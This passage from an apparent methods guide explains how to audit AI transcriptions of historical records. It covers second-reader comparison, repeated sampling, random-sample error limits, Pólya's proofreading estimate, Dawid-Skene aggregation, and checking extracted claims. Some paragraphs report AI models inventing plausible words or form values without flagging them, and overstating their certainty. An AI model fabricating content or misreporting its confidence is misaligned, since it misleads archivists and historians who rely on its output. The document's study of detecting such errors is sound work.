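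Some newer models do much better. Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled words in Lee and colleagues' test to their correct spelling. But its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was one of the models that changed "Mooss" to "Moose" in the fur-trade pages. The scrambled words were clearly printed, so a good score on them doesn't prove that a model will preserve misspellings in handwriting.

### Choosing a different kind of second reader

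An older recognition program seems a better second reader than another vision-language model because it is less likely to share the first model's expectations about language, but it makes many more mistakes. On the fur-trade pages, the original Transkribus Titan model got 13.2% of words wrong on the lenient count. Comparing it with Gemini 3 Pro would produce at least 1,180 flags, more than three times as many as comparing the two AI models did. Yi considered using recognition programs for the French directories but found their output too noisy for a useful comparison.

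An overseer can reduce the number of flags by comparing only the important fields. In the estate ledger, the older program could read just the payments column, and a person would check only the sums where its reading differed from the AI model's. The older program might still misread the blotted 3 as an 8, since that error comes from the ink rather than from expectations about language.

The second model should transcribe the page itself rather than score the first model's transcription. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 1,000 pages of modern documents that people had graded for accuracy. In one, a model scored the transcription after looking at it and the page. In the other, the same model transcribed the page, and a program measured how far the two texts differed. On F1, which combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its findings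 that are correct, comparison scored 48 to 51 out of 100, depending on the model, and judging scored 36 to 40.

Comparing two readings worked best on the worst transcriptions, with F1 scores of 65 to 70. On nearly perfect ones, judging scored higher with two of the three models. Comparison therefore seems more useful for finding bad pages than for certifying good ones, though it still makes many mistakes on bad pages.

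A model acting as judge may also favour models that resemble it. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could mark objectively, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

### Reading the same page five times

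Comparing repeated readings of the same page requires only one model. Mattingly (2026), in *Where the Readings Disagree*, describes a small program that reads a manuscript page five times and marks the words that differ between readings. Its model is small enough to run on a laptop and was trained on about 33,000 pages of medieval manuscripts. The model's character error rate was about 12% on pages not used in training.

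A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it always takes the most likely piece, all five runs will give the same transcription. Mattingly's program instead uses sampling, which picks at random but favours the more probable pieces. A setting called temperature controls how much it favours them, and the program's default is 0.7. After the five runs, it:

1. compares every run with every other and chooses the one that differs least from the rest, known as the medoid;
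2. aligns the other four runs with it, character by character;
3. gives each word a score, which is the share of runs that wrote exactly that word in that place;
4. flags words that score below 50%.

The medoid is the most typical reading, but it may not be correct. Mattingly tried the method on a Latin gospel book and two pages of Old English. The gospel book is in Caroline minuscule, a clear, rounded medieval script that appeared often in the model's training data, which included no Old English. On the Latin page, the average agreement was 89%. All five runs agreed on 71 of the 96 words, and 11 words scored below 50%. In one line, only the medoid had "Dñe." (an abbreviation of *Domine*, "Lord"), so that word scored 20%.

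The agreement score measures how consistently the model reads a word, and it can misread a word the same way every time, so an average agreement of 89% doesn't mean that 89% of the words are right. Suppose the model gives "Moose" odds of 50 to 1 over "Mooss". A temperature of 0.7 raises those odds to the power of 1/0.7, which makes them about 270 to 1. All five runs will then produce "Moose" about 98% of the time, giving the word a perfect score. If the two readings instead had probabilities of 60% and 40%, all five runs would agree only about 11% of the time at the same temperature. Repetition is therefore good at exposing uncertain readings, but it misses most of the mistakes to which the model assigns a high probability.

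The same weakness appears in other tasks. Liu had one model produce twelve solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The most common answer was right 37% of the time. Choosing from the same solutions by agreement among models from different families gave the right answer 57% of the time, the most that any method of choosing could have achieved. When Zhang and colleagues tested repeated readings of document images, voting among three runs of one model lowered the average score, but a method that gave more weight to runs resembling the others raised it by about 2%.

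Running the same model several times does have practical advantages. On a fast laptop, each run of Mattingly's model takes 7 to 13 seconds for a full page, and the images never have to leave the archive. The program also shows how closely each run matches the others, so a run that skips or repeats a passage stands out. Catching even those failures would be worthwhile for an archive like the Uruguayan one, which can't send its records to an outside company.

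### Scripts that only one model reads well

Comparing models requires at least two that can read the material. That is easy for English, but Semnani and colleagues found large gaps for some other languages in 2025. These were the two best similarity scores on handwriting, where 100% is a perfect match:

| Language | Best system | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Turkish | 69.1% | 45.7% |
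| Japanese | 59.6% | 18.0% |
| Khmer | 27.2% | 25.7% |

Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but the problem remains wherever one model is much better than the other. A second reader with a score of 18% would disagree with the first on nearly every word, so the disagreements would not help anyone decide which words to check. For Khmer, neither reader could produce a usable first draft.

A reader of Humphries's article reported that, in their tests on Polish handwriting, no other company's model matched Gemini, which left only two Gemini models to compare. That is probably better than nothing, but the two are likely to share more errors than models from different companies. The agreement rates from the English test should not be applied to such a pair.

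An archive with enough transcribed pages could train its own model as a second reader. Semnani and colleagues trained a small model and raised its score on Japanese handwriting from about 5% to about 60%. With too few transcriptions for training, the overseer can run the model repeatedly to find where its readings vary, but will still need a person who reads the script to find the mistakes it makes consistently.

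### Measuring independence before relying on it

An overseer can measure how many errors two models share before using them on a whole collection. For this test, a person should transcribe a random sample of pages from the collection without seeing any AI output. If the person starts from a model's draft and overlooks a mistake, that mistake becomes part of the ground truth, and every model that repeats it is marked correct.

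Both models then read the sample with the same settings and instructions that the overseer plans to use later. A program aligns their transcriptions with the ground truth and counts the first model's errors and how many of them the second model repeats exactly:

Catch rate = 1 − (identical errors / first model's errors)

If we treat the two extra models as one second reader, this is 1 − 33/139, or 76%, for the fur-trade pages. The overseer should also count the false alarms, since they determine how much work the reviewer will have.

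The share of words on which the models agree is a poor substitute for this count. Two independent readers who are each 99% accurate will agree on about 98% of words, simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues build on an earlier measure that removes this effect:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the earlier version, two readers agree on a word if both are right or both are wrong. For two 99% accurate readers, chance agreement is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02%. Observed agreement of 98% gives a k of about zero, which means their errors are independent. Agreement of 99% gives about 0.5, and 100% gives 1. Two percentage points of raw agreement therefore separate independent errors from errors on all the same words. Goel and colleagues' own measure counts two different mistakes on the same word as a disagreement,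 which suits transcription better because comparing the two transcripts would expose them.

The sample must contain enough errors, as well as enough words, to estimate the second model's catch rate. At Gemini 3 Pro's error rate, five pages would contain about 14 errors. If the second model exposed 11 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Even if the first model makes 30 errors and the second repeats none of them, the true share of repeated errors could still be as high as 10%.

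The second model's catch rate should be measured separately for names, numbers and ordinary words. The model might catch nearly all the misspelled surnames but few of the wrong digits, and an overall rate would not show the difference. For the estate ledger, checking 500 payments would be better than transcribing a few pages in full.

The result applies only to those versions of the models and to similar pages. Yi recommends that a person keep checking a random selection of the values the models agree on while the work is under way. These checks can reveal if the models start to share more errors, perhaps because a company has updated one of them or the next ledger is in a different clerk's hand.

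## How can the remaining errors be estimated when nobody has the right answers?

An overseer can estimate how much of a finished transcription is wrong without having all the right answers. The most dependable way is to pick a few hundred items at random, have someone read them from the images, and count the machine's mistakes. Other methods use only the machine readings. They take almost no extra work, but they rest on assumptions that can't be confirmed from those readings. When AI models share errors, those assumptions usually fail in a way that makes the transcription look more accurate than it is.

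### What a clean sample proves

Suppose someone checks 300 payments drawn at random from the invented estate's ledgers and finds every one correct. The error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by luck. If a share p of all payments is wrong, each payment drawn has a chance of 1 − p of being right, and the chance that n payments in a row are right is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

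(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 random checks turn up no errors, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the payments are wrong. In ledgers with 40,000 payments, up to 400 could still be wrong. The formula does not include the size of the collection, so the same result from 300 random checks would give the same 1% limit for four million payments.

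Most samples contain some errors, and the 3 then becomes a larger number:

| Errors found | Upper limit on the true rate | Limit after 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 5.7% |

Strict error limits take many checks to prove. Showing that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong requires 3,000 checks without an error, because a system with exactly that error rate would pass only 5% of the time. A system would need an error rate of about one in 28,500 to have a 90% chance of passing.

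The limits also assume that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 80% of them, 300 checks that find no errors put the limit at 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. The checker is less likely to miss errors if they write down each payment from the image before looking at the machine's version.

### Which items to draw

A project on legal records at the University of Greifswald adapted random sampling to handwriting. Heigl (2020) explains in *Test samples* that the project had 16,500 pages from 1583 to 1627 and wanted to test a recognition model on material not used in its training. It took 600 pages at regular intervals. Software detected 16,747 lines on them and picked 900 at random, and people then transcribed those 900 as ground truth.

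At about 28 lines a page, 900 lines would have filled only 32 whole pages, so sampling single lines let the project test far more of the collection for the same amount of typing. But the software can pick only from the lines it has detected, so a line it overlooked can never enter the sample. An overseer who samples lines or database entries also needs to check some whole pages for missing text.

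Spreading the sample over many pages matters because errors cluster. Suppose a checker reads all 50 payments on each of 20 random pages and finds no errors. Counted as 1,000 separate checks, this puts the limit at 0.3%. But if nearly all the errors in the collection are on a few ruined pages, the checker has really tested only 20 things, and the 3/n rule allows up to 15% of pages to be ruined. Survey statisticians use a formula that covers the cases in between:

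Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

m is the number of items checked on each page, and ρ (rho) measures how much items on the same page resemble each other, from 0 if errors are independent to 1 if every page is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If ρ is only 0.1, the 1,000 payments give about as much information as 170 drawn individually. Some clustering is likely in practice. In Levchenko's tests on old Russian books, several models made more errors on documents with more lines (a correlation of up to 0.55) and with more complex layouts (up to 0.39).

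The overseer should also draw separate samples for different hands, periods and page conditions, because error rates can differ several-fold between them. In *Judge a Book by its Cover* (2025), a study of multi-page handwritten documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a character error rate (CER) of 7.86% on documents with archaic language and 3.00% on the rest. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) reports that two recognition models made more mistakes on black-and-white scans than on colour ones, and that their error rates were highest on short lines. Ledgers consist mostly of short lines, so they may have higher error rates too.

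A single random sample may include too few items from a small group to estimate its error rate well. If one clerk wrote 90% of the estate's payments and another wrote 10%, a sample of 300 will contain about 30 by the second clerk. If the AI read all 30 correctly, its error rate on that clerk's payments could still be as high as 10%. Checking 300 payments from each clerk solves this, but the overseer must then weight the results by each clerk's share of the payments. If the AI misread 1% of the first clerk's payments and 10% of the second's, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. Pooling the 600 checks without weighting them would give 5.5%.

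Some collections have too many hands for anyone to measure an error rate for each. Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material*, worked on about 12,000 surviving sixteenth-century letters to and from Heinrich Bullinger. More than 350 of the correspondents wrote to him only once. An overseer could group these one-letter writers and sample them separately from the frequent correspondents.

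The overseer should choose the sample only after the output is final. If the people running the system know which pages will be checked, they can adjust the instructions until those pages come out right, and the score will no longer represent the other pages. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its instructions, each of which gets 2% of payments wrong, and tests them on 100 payments. Each version has a 13% chance of making no errors on the test. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will make none. The team can still use such a test to choose a version, but it then needs a fresh sample to measure that version's error rate.

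### An acceptance test for early printed books

The Text Creation Partnership, which produced searchable texts of early printed books, used random checks to decide whether to accept its suppliers' work. According to the partnership's *The results of keying instead of OCR*, the suppliers double-keyed every page. The University of Michigan's *Minimum standards for text capture*, which draw on the partnership's rules, allow at most one error in 20,000 characters. Staff proofread at least 5% of the text, and a text that fails goes back to the supplier to correct or redo.

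The Text Creation Partnership's *Proofing EEBO materials (unbatched files)* tells proofreaders to draw the sample from the delivered file with a script, so the supplier cannot prepare for it. The Partnership's *Keying/Coding Specifications* promise that any change to the scoring policy will be announced in advance and will not apply to earlier work.

In a sample of 20,000 characters, the supplier may make one error. Proofreaders usually forgive one more. When errors are rare and independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of finding exactly k of them in a sample that would contain λ (lambda) on average:

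P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A text with three times the permitted error rate averages three errors per 20,000 characters. The chance of finding none or one in a sample of that size is e^(−3) × (1 + 3), or 20%. Allowing a second error adds e^(−3) × 4.5, which raises the chance of passing to 42%.

| True errors per 20,000 characters | Passes with one error allowed | Passes with two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
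| 1 (at the limit) | 74% | 92% |
| 2 | 41% | 68% |
| 3 | 20% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 12% |

Allowing the extra error is reasonable because, as the top row shows, the test would otherwise reject about a quarter of the texts that are exactly at the limit. But with a sample this small, the test cannot be both fair to suppliers and strict with bad texts. With a larger sample of 100,000 characters and five errors allowed, a text with three times the permitted error rate would pass only 0.3% of the time, or 0.8% with the extra error.

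The number of characters in the sample therefore matters far more than the percentage. A 5% sample gives 20,000 characters from a book of 400,000, but only 5,000 from a text of 100,000. If one error is forgiven, a 100,000-character text with three times the permitted error rate would pass 83% of the time. The partnership could group short texts to get an adequate sample, and it usually pardoned books of five to ten pages because the proofreader had effectively read and corrected the whole book. An AI overseer can also group short texts, as long as the same system produced them all.

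An overseer also has to decide how to count an omission. Under the Michigan standards, most omissions count as one error, whatever their length, but every missing character may be counted if omissions are common. In a list of examples from the Text Creation Partnership, leaving "The SCENE," out of a stage direction counts as nine errors. If an AI system sometimes skips a paragraph, the counting method could determine whether a text passes, so it is better to report omissions separately.

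### Why an audit of AI must count guesses

The partnership's proofreaders sorted problems into five groups and counted only two against the supplier: misreadings that a careful keyer should have avoided, and legible text that the keyer had marked illegible. They did not count misreadings caused by damage to the original, or letters that the keyer had supplied even though they were more or less completely missing from the page.

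According to the Michigan standards, if only wrong letters counted, keyers could protect their scores by marking every doubtful letter as illegible. The university preferred a fuller text, even with some errors, so it penalised needless "illegible" marks and excused bad guesses. A brilliant guess could make up for a minor error elsewhere. The partnership excused misreadings such as "live" for "love" and "bed kindred" for "had hindred".

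This made sense for human keyers, who tended to give up too easily. Vision-language models tend to invent text instead. Several models in Gardella and colleagues' study wrote plausible words where the page had no recoverable text. The partnership's rules would not have counted those words as errors, but a model that correctly marked the damaged patch would have lost a point for being too cautious about a faint word next to it. An overseer who used these rules to choose between models would tend to choose the one that invents more.

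A simple scoring rule shows how to change the incentive. Give one point for a correct letter, nothing for an "illegible" mark, and minus c points for a wrong letter. A guess with a chance p of being right is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong guess, c, is 0, a model should always guess, but if c is 9, it should guess only when its reading is at least 90% likely to be right. The penalty affects which model and instructions score best, but not how a model reads a page.

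Where no ink survives, even a correct guess should count as an error unless the system labels it as supplied, because the next reader will take it for something the clerk wrote. The auditor therefore has to record what is legible as well as what is correct. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) does this for modern identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. It uses artificially damaged images, with the parts that remain reliable marked, to test whether a model distinguishes what it can see from what it can only guess.

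In its notes on scoring, the partnership warned that guessing has risks even when the guesses are good, because a keyer who often works out damaged words from context is more likely to do the same with "perfectly clear words". Something similar happened in the Uruguayan records, where most of the swapped names came from legible images.

### Pólya's estimate from two proofreaders

In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya published a way to estimate how many errors remain in a text after two people have proofread it separately. It needs no ground truth for the errors they missed. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* gives the derivation. Suppose the text contains M errors, and the proofreaders notice shares p and q of them. They will find about a = pM and b = qM errors. If one proofreader's chance of noticing an error does not depend on whether the other noticed it, about c = pqM errors will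 be on both lists. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c removes the unknown shares:

M ≈ ab/c

Between them, the proofreaders have found a + b − c different errors. Subtracting this from M leaves:

Errors remaining ≈ (a − c)(b − c)/c

If one proofreader finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 20 are on both lists, the text had about 36 errors. The proofreaders have found 34, so about two remain.

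Pólya's readers soon pointed out that the idea was older. Demographers had used it since at least 1949 to estimate births and deaths from incomplete records. The formula divides by c, the number of errors the lists have in common, so it fails when they share none. One reader suggested using c + 1 instead. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) has since supplied the rigorous theorem that Pólya's argument lacked.

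But the formula assumes that the proofreaders miss errors independently, and real readers may not. Suppose there are ten more errors that neither proofreader can see, perhaps because both expect "Moose" and never notice that the writer put "Mooss". The lists still have 30, 24 and 20 entries, so the formula still estimates that two errors remain, when there are now twelve.

The estimate can be too low even if proofreaders have some chance of catching every error. Suppose a text has 100 errors, half of them easy to spot and half hard. Two proofreaders work independently, and each catches 95% of the easy errors and 55% of the hard ones. Each finds about 75 errors, and about 60 are on both lists. The formula predicts between three and four remaining errors, but about ten remain. The lists overlap heavily because both proofreaders catch nearly all the easy errors, which makes them look more thorough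 than they are.

In *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, Tierney (1983) similarly warned against models that treat all misprints as equally visible. Most readers will spot "adn" more easily than a misspelling in a long German title. In Tierney's examples, the true number of errors left after two readings was 1.2 to 2.1 times the estimate. After four readings it was up to 22 times the estimate, because nearly all the errors left by then were hard to see. Tierney suggested grouping errors that are about equally easy to notice and counting each group separately. An overseer could do this for names, numbers and ordinary words. This would help estimate the errors that are hard to notice, but not those that checkers can't notice at all.

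The fur-trade pages allow a real test of Pólya's formula, with AI models as the proofreaders. A reply to a reader on Generative History, the newsletter that published the experiment, gives separate counts for the two models that checked Gemini 3 Pro's transcription. Gemini 3.5 Flash exposed 74 of the 139 errors and Claude Opus 4.7 exposed 89. Together they exposed 106, so 57 were common to both. The formula predicts (74 − 57) × (89 − 57)/57, or about ten remaining errors, but there were 33, all shared by the three models. The estimated total of 116 errors looks reasonably close to the actual 139, but the estimate of remaining errors, which is the number an overseer wants, was less than a third of the true figure.

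The formula can also overestimate the remaining errors if one checker is good at names and the other at numbers, because their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. For AI models with similar training, an underestimate is the greater danger. An overseer can therefore take a high estimate from Pólya's formula as a warning that a text needs more work, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the text is nearly clean.

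### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that goes further than Pólya's. It estimates, without an answer key, how often each reader makes each kind of mistake and how likely each possible answer is. It works best when readers choose from a fixed set, such as the ten digits or a list of occupation codes.

Each reader has a table of probabilities, known as a confusion matrix. For a reader of digits, one entry might be the chance of writing 8 when the clerk wrote 3. The method works in a loop:

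1. Make a first guess at every answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count each reader's mistakes to fill in the tables.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to reliable readers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the readers' probabilities together:

P(answer | readings) ∝ P(answer) × P(reading 1 | answer) × P(reading 2 | answer) × …

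Suppose three models read the first figure of Weller's payment, which must be a 3 or an 8, and the two figures are equally common in the ledger. Model A reads such figures correctly 95% of the time and gives a 3. Models B and C are each right 80% of the time and both give an 8. The score for a 3 is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038, and the score for an 8 is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. The 3 is slightly more likely, at 54%, even though two of the three models gave an 8.

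The multiplication is valid only if the readers' mistakes are independent given the true answer, which Pólya's formula also assumes. If a model D, also right 80% of the time, gives an 8, the calculation now makes the 8 more likely, at 77%. But if B, C and D always make the same mistakes, they should count as one reading. The comparison is then 0.95 × 0.2 against 0.05 × 0.8, which makes the 3 83% likely.

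The repeated steps can make this worse. If three models always agree, the method tends to treat their shared mistakes as correct, rate all three as highly reliable and give a low rating to a fourth that disagrees. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with three AI judges, two of which share training data. In that case, assuming the judges are independent leads to the wrong answer even with the correct error rate for each judge.

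A few human answers can give the method a better starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine two AI models' labels for comments in computer code, starting from 400 labels made by people. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which combines several AI models, cites earlier research in which even a small number of known correct answers greatly improved estimates of readers' quality. However, the human answers don't make the remaining readings independent.

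### Can software predict accuracy without ground truth?

Ströbel and colleagues tried to judge transcriptions by how much they look like real language. They needed such a test because about 3,000 of Bullinger's letters had no transcription, and they had to choose among many versions of their recognition model.

One simple measure, the token ratio, is the share of words in a transcription that also appear in a large collection of texts in the same language. Another does the same with short runs of characters instead of whole words. A third hides each word in turn and uses a language model to measure how unlikely the transcribed word is in its context. The more unlikely the words are, the worse the transcription probably is.

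The team then compared these scores with true CERs. On 825 lines from the Bullinger letters, the token ratio accounted for 95% of the variation in CER, and the measure based on runs of seven characters accounted for 99%. Seven of the ten measures ranked the best version of the recognition model first. On a test set where the versions were closer in quality, only three did.

These results compare different versions of a model on the same lines, so they do not show that the scores can distinguish a well-read page from a badly read one when the pages differ in spelling and subject. The team tested Latin and left open whether the language-model score would work for the irregular German in other letters or on whole collections.

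The measures also suit older recognition software, which tends to produce nonsense such as "Tonmunti" when it fails, and nonsense lowers a word-list score. A vision-language model can raise its score by misreading "Mooss" as "Moose", and misreading £3 10s. as £8 10s. does not change the score. An overseer can use these measures to find garbled or repetitive pages, but a vision-language model may score highly only because it writes good English.

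The recognition program's own confidence scores can also help estimate errors. In *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, Bubula, Baierer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score that Tesseract gives each word can predict the word error rate of old printed pages. On three sets of pages with ground truth, a linear relationship accounted for 65% to 90% of the variation. The team then collected confidence scores for almost five million pages at the Berlin State Library. Average confidence rose from 0.67 for fifteenth-century books to 0.88 for twentieth-century ones, which is another reason to sample by period.

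Turning confidence into an error rate takes care, though. The collection's average confidence was 0.785. The line fitted to one test set converts this to a word error rate of about 8%, but the line fitted to another set, which used a different Tesseract model, gives about 27%. The higher figure is the relevant one because the library ran the second model on its collection. Without ground truth for that model and similar pages, an overseer could easily have chosen the wrong line.

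Confidence is less useful for finding individual errors in handwriting. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) describes a recognition model for Old Nepali manuscripts with a character error rate of about 5%. The paper flags a piece of text as a possible error when the probabilities of the model's first and second choices are close. At the best setting, this flagged only 26% of the wrong pieces, and 36% of the flags were real errors.

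The flags were still of some use to a proofreader. For about half of the flagged errors, the right answer was among the model's top three choices, so software could have suggested it.

Gardella and colleagues leave open whether a vision-language model's internal probabilities would reveal its invented words and swapped names. Asking the model how sure it is seems less promising, because earlier research cited in *IFRS Compliance Verification* found that language models systematically overstate their certainty.

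An overseer can test any of these scores on a random sample. If a model gives 200 of the sampled payments a confidence of 99%, about two should be wrong. If 20 are wrong, the overseer should treat 99% as 90% for that model and that kind of page.

### What only a fresh reading can establish

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how the models' mistakes are related, AI models' answers to yes-or-no questions cannot alone reveal the true error rate. For example, models asked whether each payment is wrong might give the same mixture of answers for right payments as for wrong ones, so any error rate from 0% to 100% would fit the data equally well. Assuming that the models flag wrong payments at least as often as right ones does not help, because they could still flag both equally often.

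Nobody thinks that good models are that uninformative. The difficulty is that the overseer needs to know how informative they are on this collection, and somebody has to measure it. Chen and colleagues show what such a measurement makes possible. Let w be the share of payments that a model flags as wrong. Suppose a human check establishes that it flags at least a share a of the wrong payments and passes at least a share b of the right ones. The true error rate then lies between two limits:

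(w + b − 1)/b ≤ true error rate ≤ w/a

If the model flags 4% of payments, catches at least 75% of the wrong ones and passes at least 97% of the right ones, between 1.0% and 5.3% of payments are wrong. This range is wide, but it holds regardless of how the errors are related.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that methods based on a random sample labeled by people are valid whatever pattern the model's errors follow, because the sample is random. The paper also proposes a method that can sometimes do without human labels, but notes that this method depends more on its assumptions being correct.

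Not every project needs this much proof. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) argues that research without outside validation is not automatically invalid, and compares it to relying on a dataset labelled by a single expert, which many disciplines accept. The argument is reasonable for exploratory work, but an overseer needs to measure an error rate before publishing it.

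A fresh reading is most useful for checking answers that nobody has questioned. Suppose two models read 40,000 payments and disagree on 1,600, which people then settle, leaving 38,400 on which the models agree. If someone reads a random 600 of these from the images, without seeing the models' answers, and all 600 match, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the agreed payments are wrong, or at most 192. Further comparison of the two models could not have established this. With some more arithmetic, the same sample can also be used to correct totals for the whole collection.

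The fresh reader works from the same image as the models and may also be unable to tell whether a blotted figure is a 3 or an 8. The reader should then record the figure as unreadable, without consulting the machine's answer, and the overseer should report such cases separately.

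## How is a claim checked, as opposed to a transcription?

A reader checks a transcription by comparing it with the handwriting, but checking a claim also requires reading the entry in context. In the invented estate ledger, an assistant could copy "Thos Weller mason 3 10 0" correctly and report that the estate paid Thomas Weller £3 10s. in March 1847. If the page is headed "Bills not yet settled", the estate had not yet paid him, and comparing the line letter by letter would not reveal the mistake.

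### How an accurate reading becomes a false claim

An assistant that turns a page into claims has to work out what each value refers to. *TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) tested text-recognition programs on printed American election returns. On clean pages, the best open-source program reproduced 99.0% of the digits but put only 83.7% of the figures in the right cell. Only 11 of 30 columns of votes were entirely correct. In an Iowa register from 1894, an earlier extraction had treated the Union township row as a heading, so although the digits were right, the county's totals were short by exactly that township's votes. If a whole column is shifted sideways, one candidate is credited with another's votes, but the column still adds up.

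People also put correct readings in the wrong place. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared how a language model and a person extracted data from modern ultrasound reports. The person rarely misunderstood the medicine, but often read a three-dimensional measurement correctly and then failed to split it across the three fields the database required.

A model can transcribe a name correctly but assign it the wrong role. Germany has about 1.9 million index cards recording compensation claims by victims of Nazi persecution. A card can name both the person who applied and the person who was persecuted, and a model that confused the two could record a widow as the victim. The words for these roles vary between card designs, so Vafaie, Hertling and colleagues included hints about the German terms in their instructions to the models (*End-to-end Information Extraction from Archival Records with Multimodal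 Large Language Models*, 2025).

Sometimes the meaning of an entry isn't on the page. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) worked with handwritten South African maternity records. For some questions about medical history, staff wrote 1 for a user, 2 for a former user and 3 for a non-user, although the form doesn't define these codes. A model that copied a 3 correctly but treated any entry as a "yes" would record a non-user as a user. A similar mistake is possible with the American physicians' register that Dahl and colleagues digitised, which gives the year a physician was licensed in the state where they were then living. A historian who took this year for the start of a career would mistake a physician who had moved from another state for a newly qualified one.

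Dates and money need the same care. Until 1752 the legal year in England began on 25 March, so "10 February 1723" in an English register usually falls in what is now called 1724. In seventeenth-century Scotland, £12 in local money was worth £1 sterling.

Conversely, a transcription that scores badly can support true claims. Griesshaber and Streb (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, used AI to build a dataset of 306,070 patents from printed German registers of 1877 to 1918. They compared its output for 41 pages with a carefully corrected version. Nearly 9% of the locations did not match, but often the only difference was a full stop after "Berlin" or a modern "s" where the printer had used the old long form. After some tidying, a historian counting patents by city would still assign these to the right city. In another entry, the model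 replaced *Versteinung* (turning to stone) with *Verkoksung* (turning coal into coke). This error needs only a few character corrections, but it misstates what the inventor patented.

### Error rates by type of field

Extraction accuracy differs greatly between fields, which a single overall figure does not show. The table gives the share of values that matched the reference in the patent registers and on the compensation cards.

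| Field | Printed patents | Cards, no examples given | Cards, two examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 98.9% | 91% | 91% |
| Name of person or firm | 92.2% | 85% | 80% |
| Reference number | 99.5% | 66% | 80% |
| Place (patents) or office (cards) | 91.4% | 41% | 78% |

The patent figures come from Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and Griesshaber and Streb accepted a value if at least 90% of its characters matched. The card figures come from an older open model and count only exact matches. The cards also mix print, handwriting and stamps, which makes them harder to read. Comparing the last two columns is more useful. Showing the model two similar cards with their correct answers nearly doubled its accuracy on the compensation office but made it slightly worse at names. Vafaie and colleagues suggest that examples help with predictable fields and can bias a model on open-ended ones. However,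 the test had only 78 cards, so the drop for names is about four cards.

For fully handwritten answers, Pather and colleagues first tried 17 models on four forms filled in with simulated data, then used the results to help choose models for a test on 49 real forms. The latest Google and OpenAI models were correct about 85% of the time on fields with a fixed set of answers. On free text, even the best model had a word error rate of 50%. When a model could not interpret a field, it left a blank, chose the closest plausible value or invented one, without flagging the problem. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of invention, at 6%.

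Misread characters cause only some of these errors. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the 260 errors that a small OpenAI model made on scanned cognitive tests. Misread numbers caused 35% of them, ambiguous clock drawings caused 31%, and in 14% the model gave numbers that were not on the form. The model also sometimes took values from the wrong row.

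Errors in the structure of a table may be easier to fix than misread digits. *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data* (2025) reports on a system that reads county tables of vehicle registrations. The system reduced critical parsing errors from 61.4% to 0.35%, but 3.3% of the numbers it linked to the reference data still differed from the reference values.

Classification errors tend to repeat. The historian Jacob Polay ran 100 pages of early modern text through 15 systems that tag people, places, commodities and organisations. Active History's *Stop Choosing Tools. Start Building Them* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% and produced over 450 false tags. A typical error was tagging the "East-India Company" as the place "East India". A system that makes this mistake once will probably make it wherever the company appears, so such errors do not average out over a large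 collection.

### From claim to page, and from page to claims

An overseer can check claims in two directions. Checking a claim against the page shows whether the page supports it, and will expose wrong sums, swapped names and invented details. It won't expose a payment the assistant left out, because there is no claim to check. To find omissions, someone has to start from the page, list everything on it that belongs in the database, and look for each item in the output.

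Each direction has its own measure:

Precision = correct claims / all claims made

Recall = correct claims / all facts that should have been extracted

Suppose a ledger page has 20 payments. The assistant reports 18 of them, 17 correctly and one with the wrong sum. Its precision is 17/18, or 94%, and its recall is 17/20, or 85%. A checker who goes through all 18 claims will find the wrong sum but not the two missing payments.

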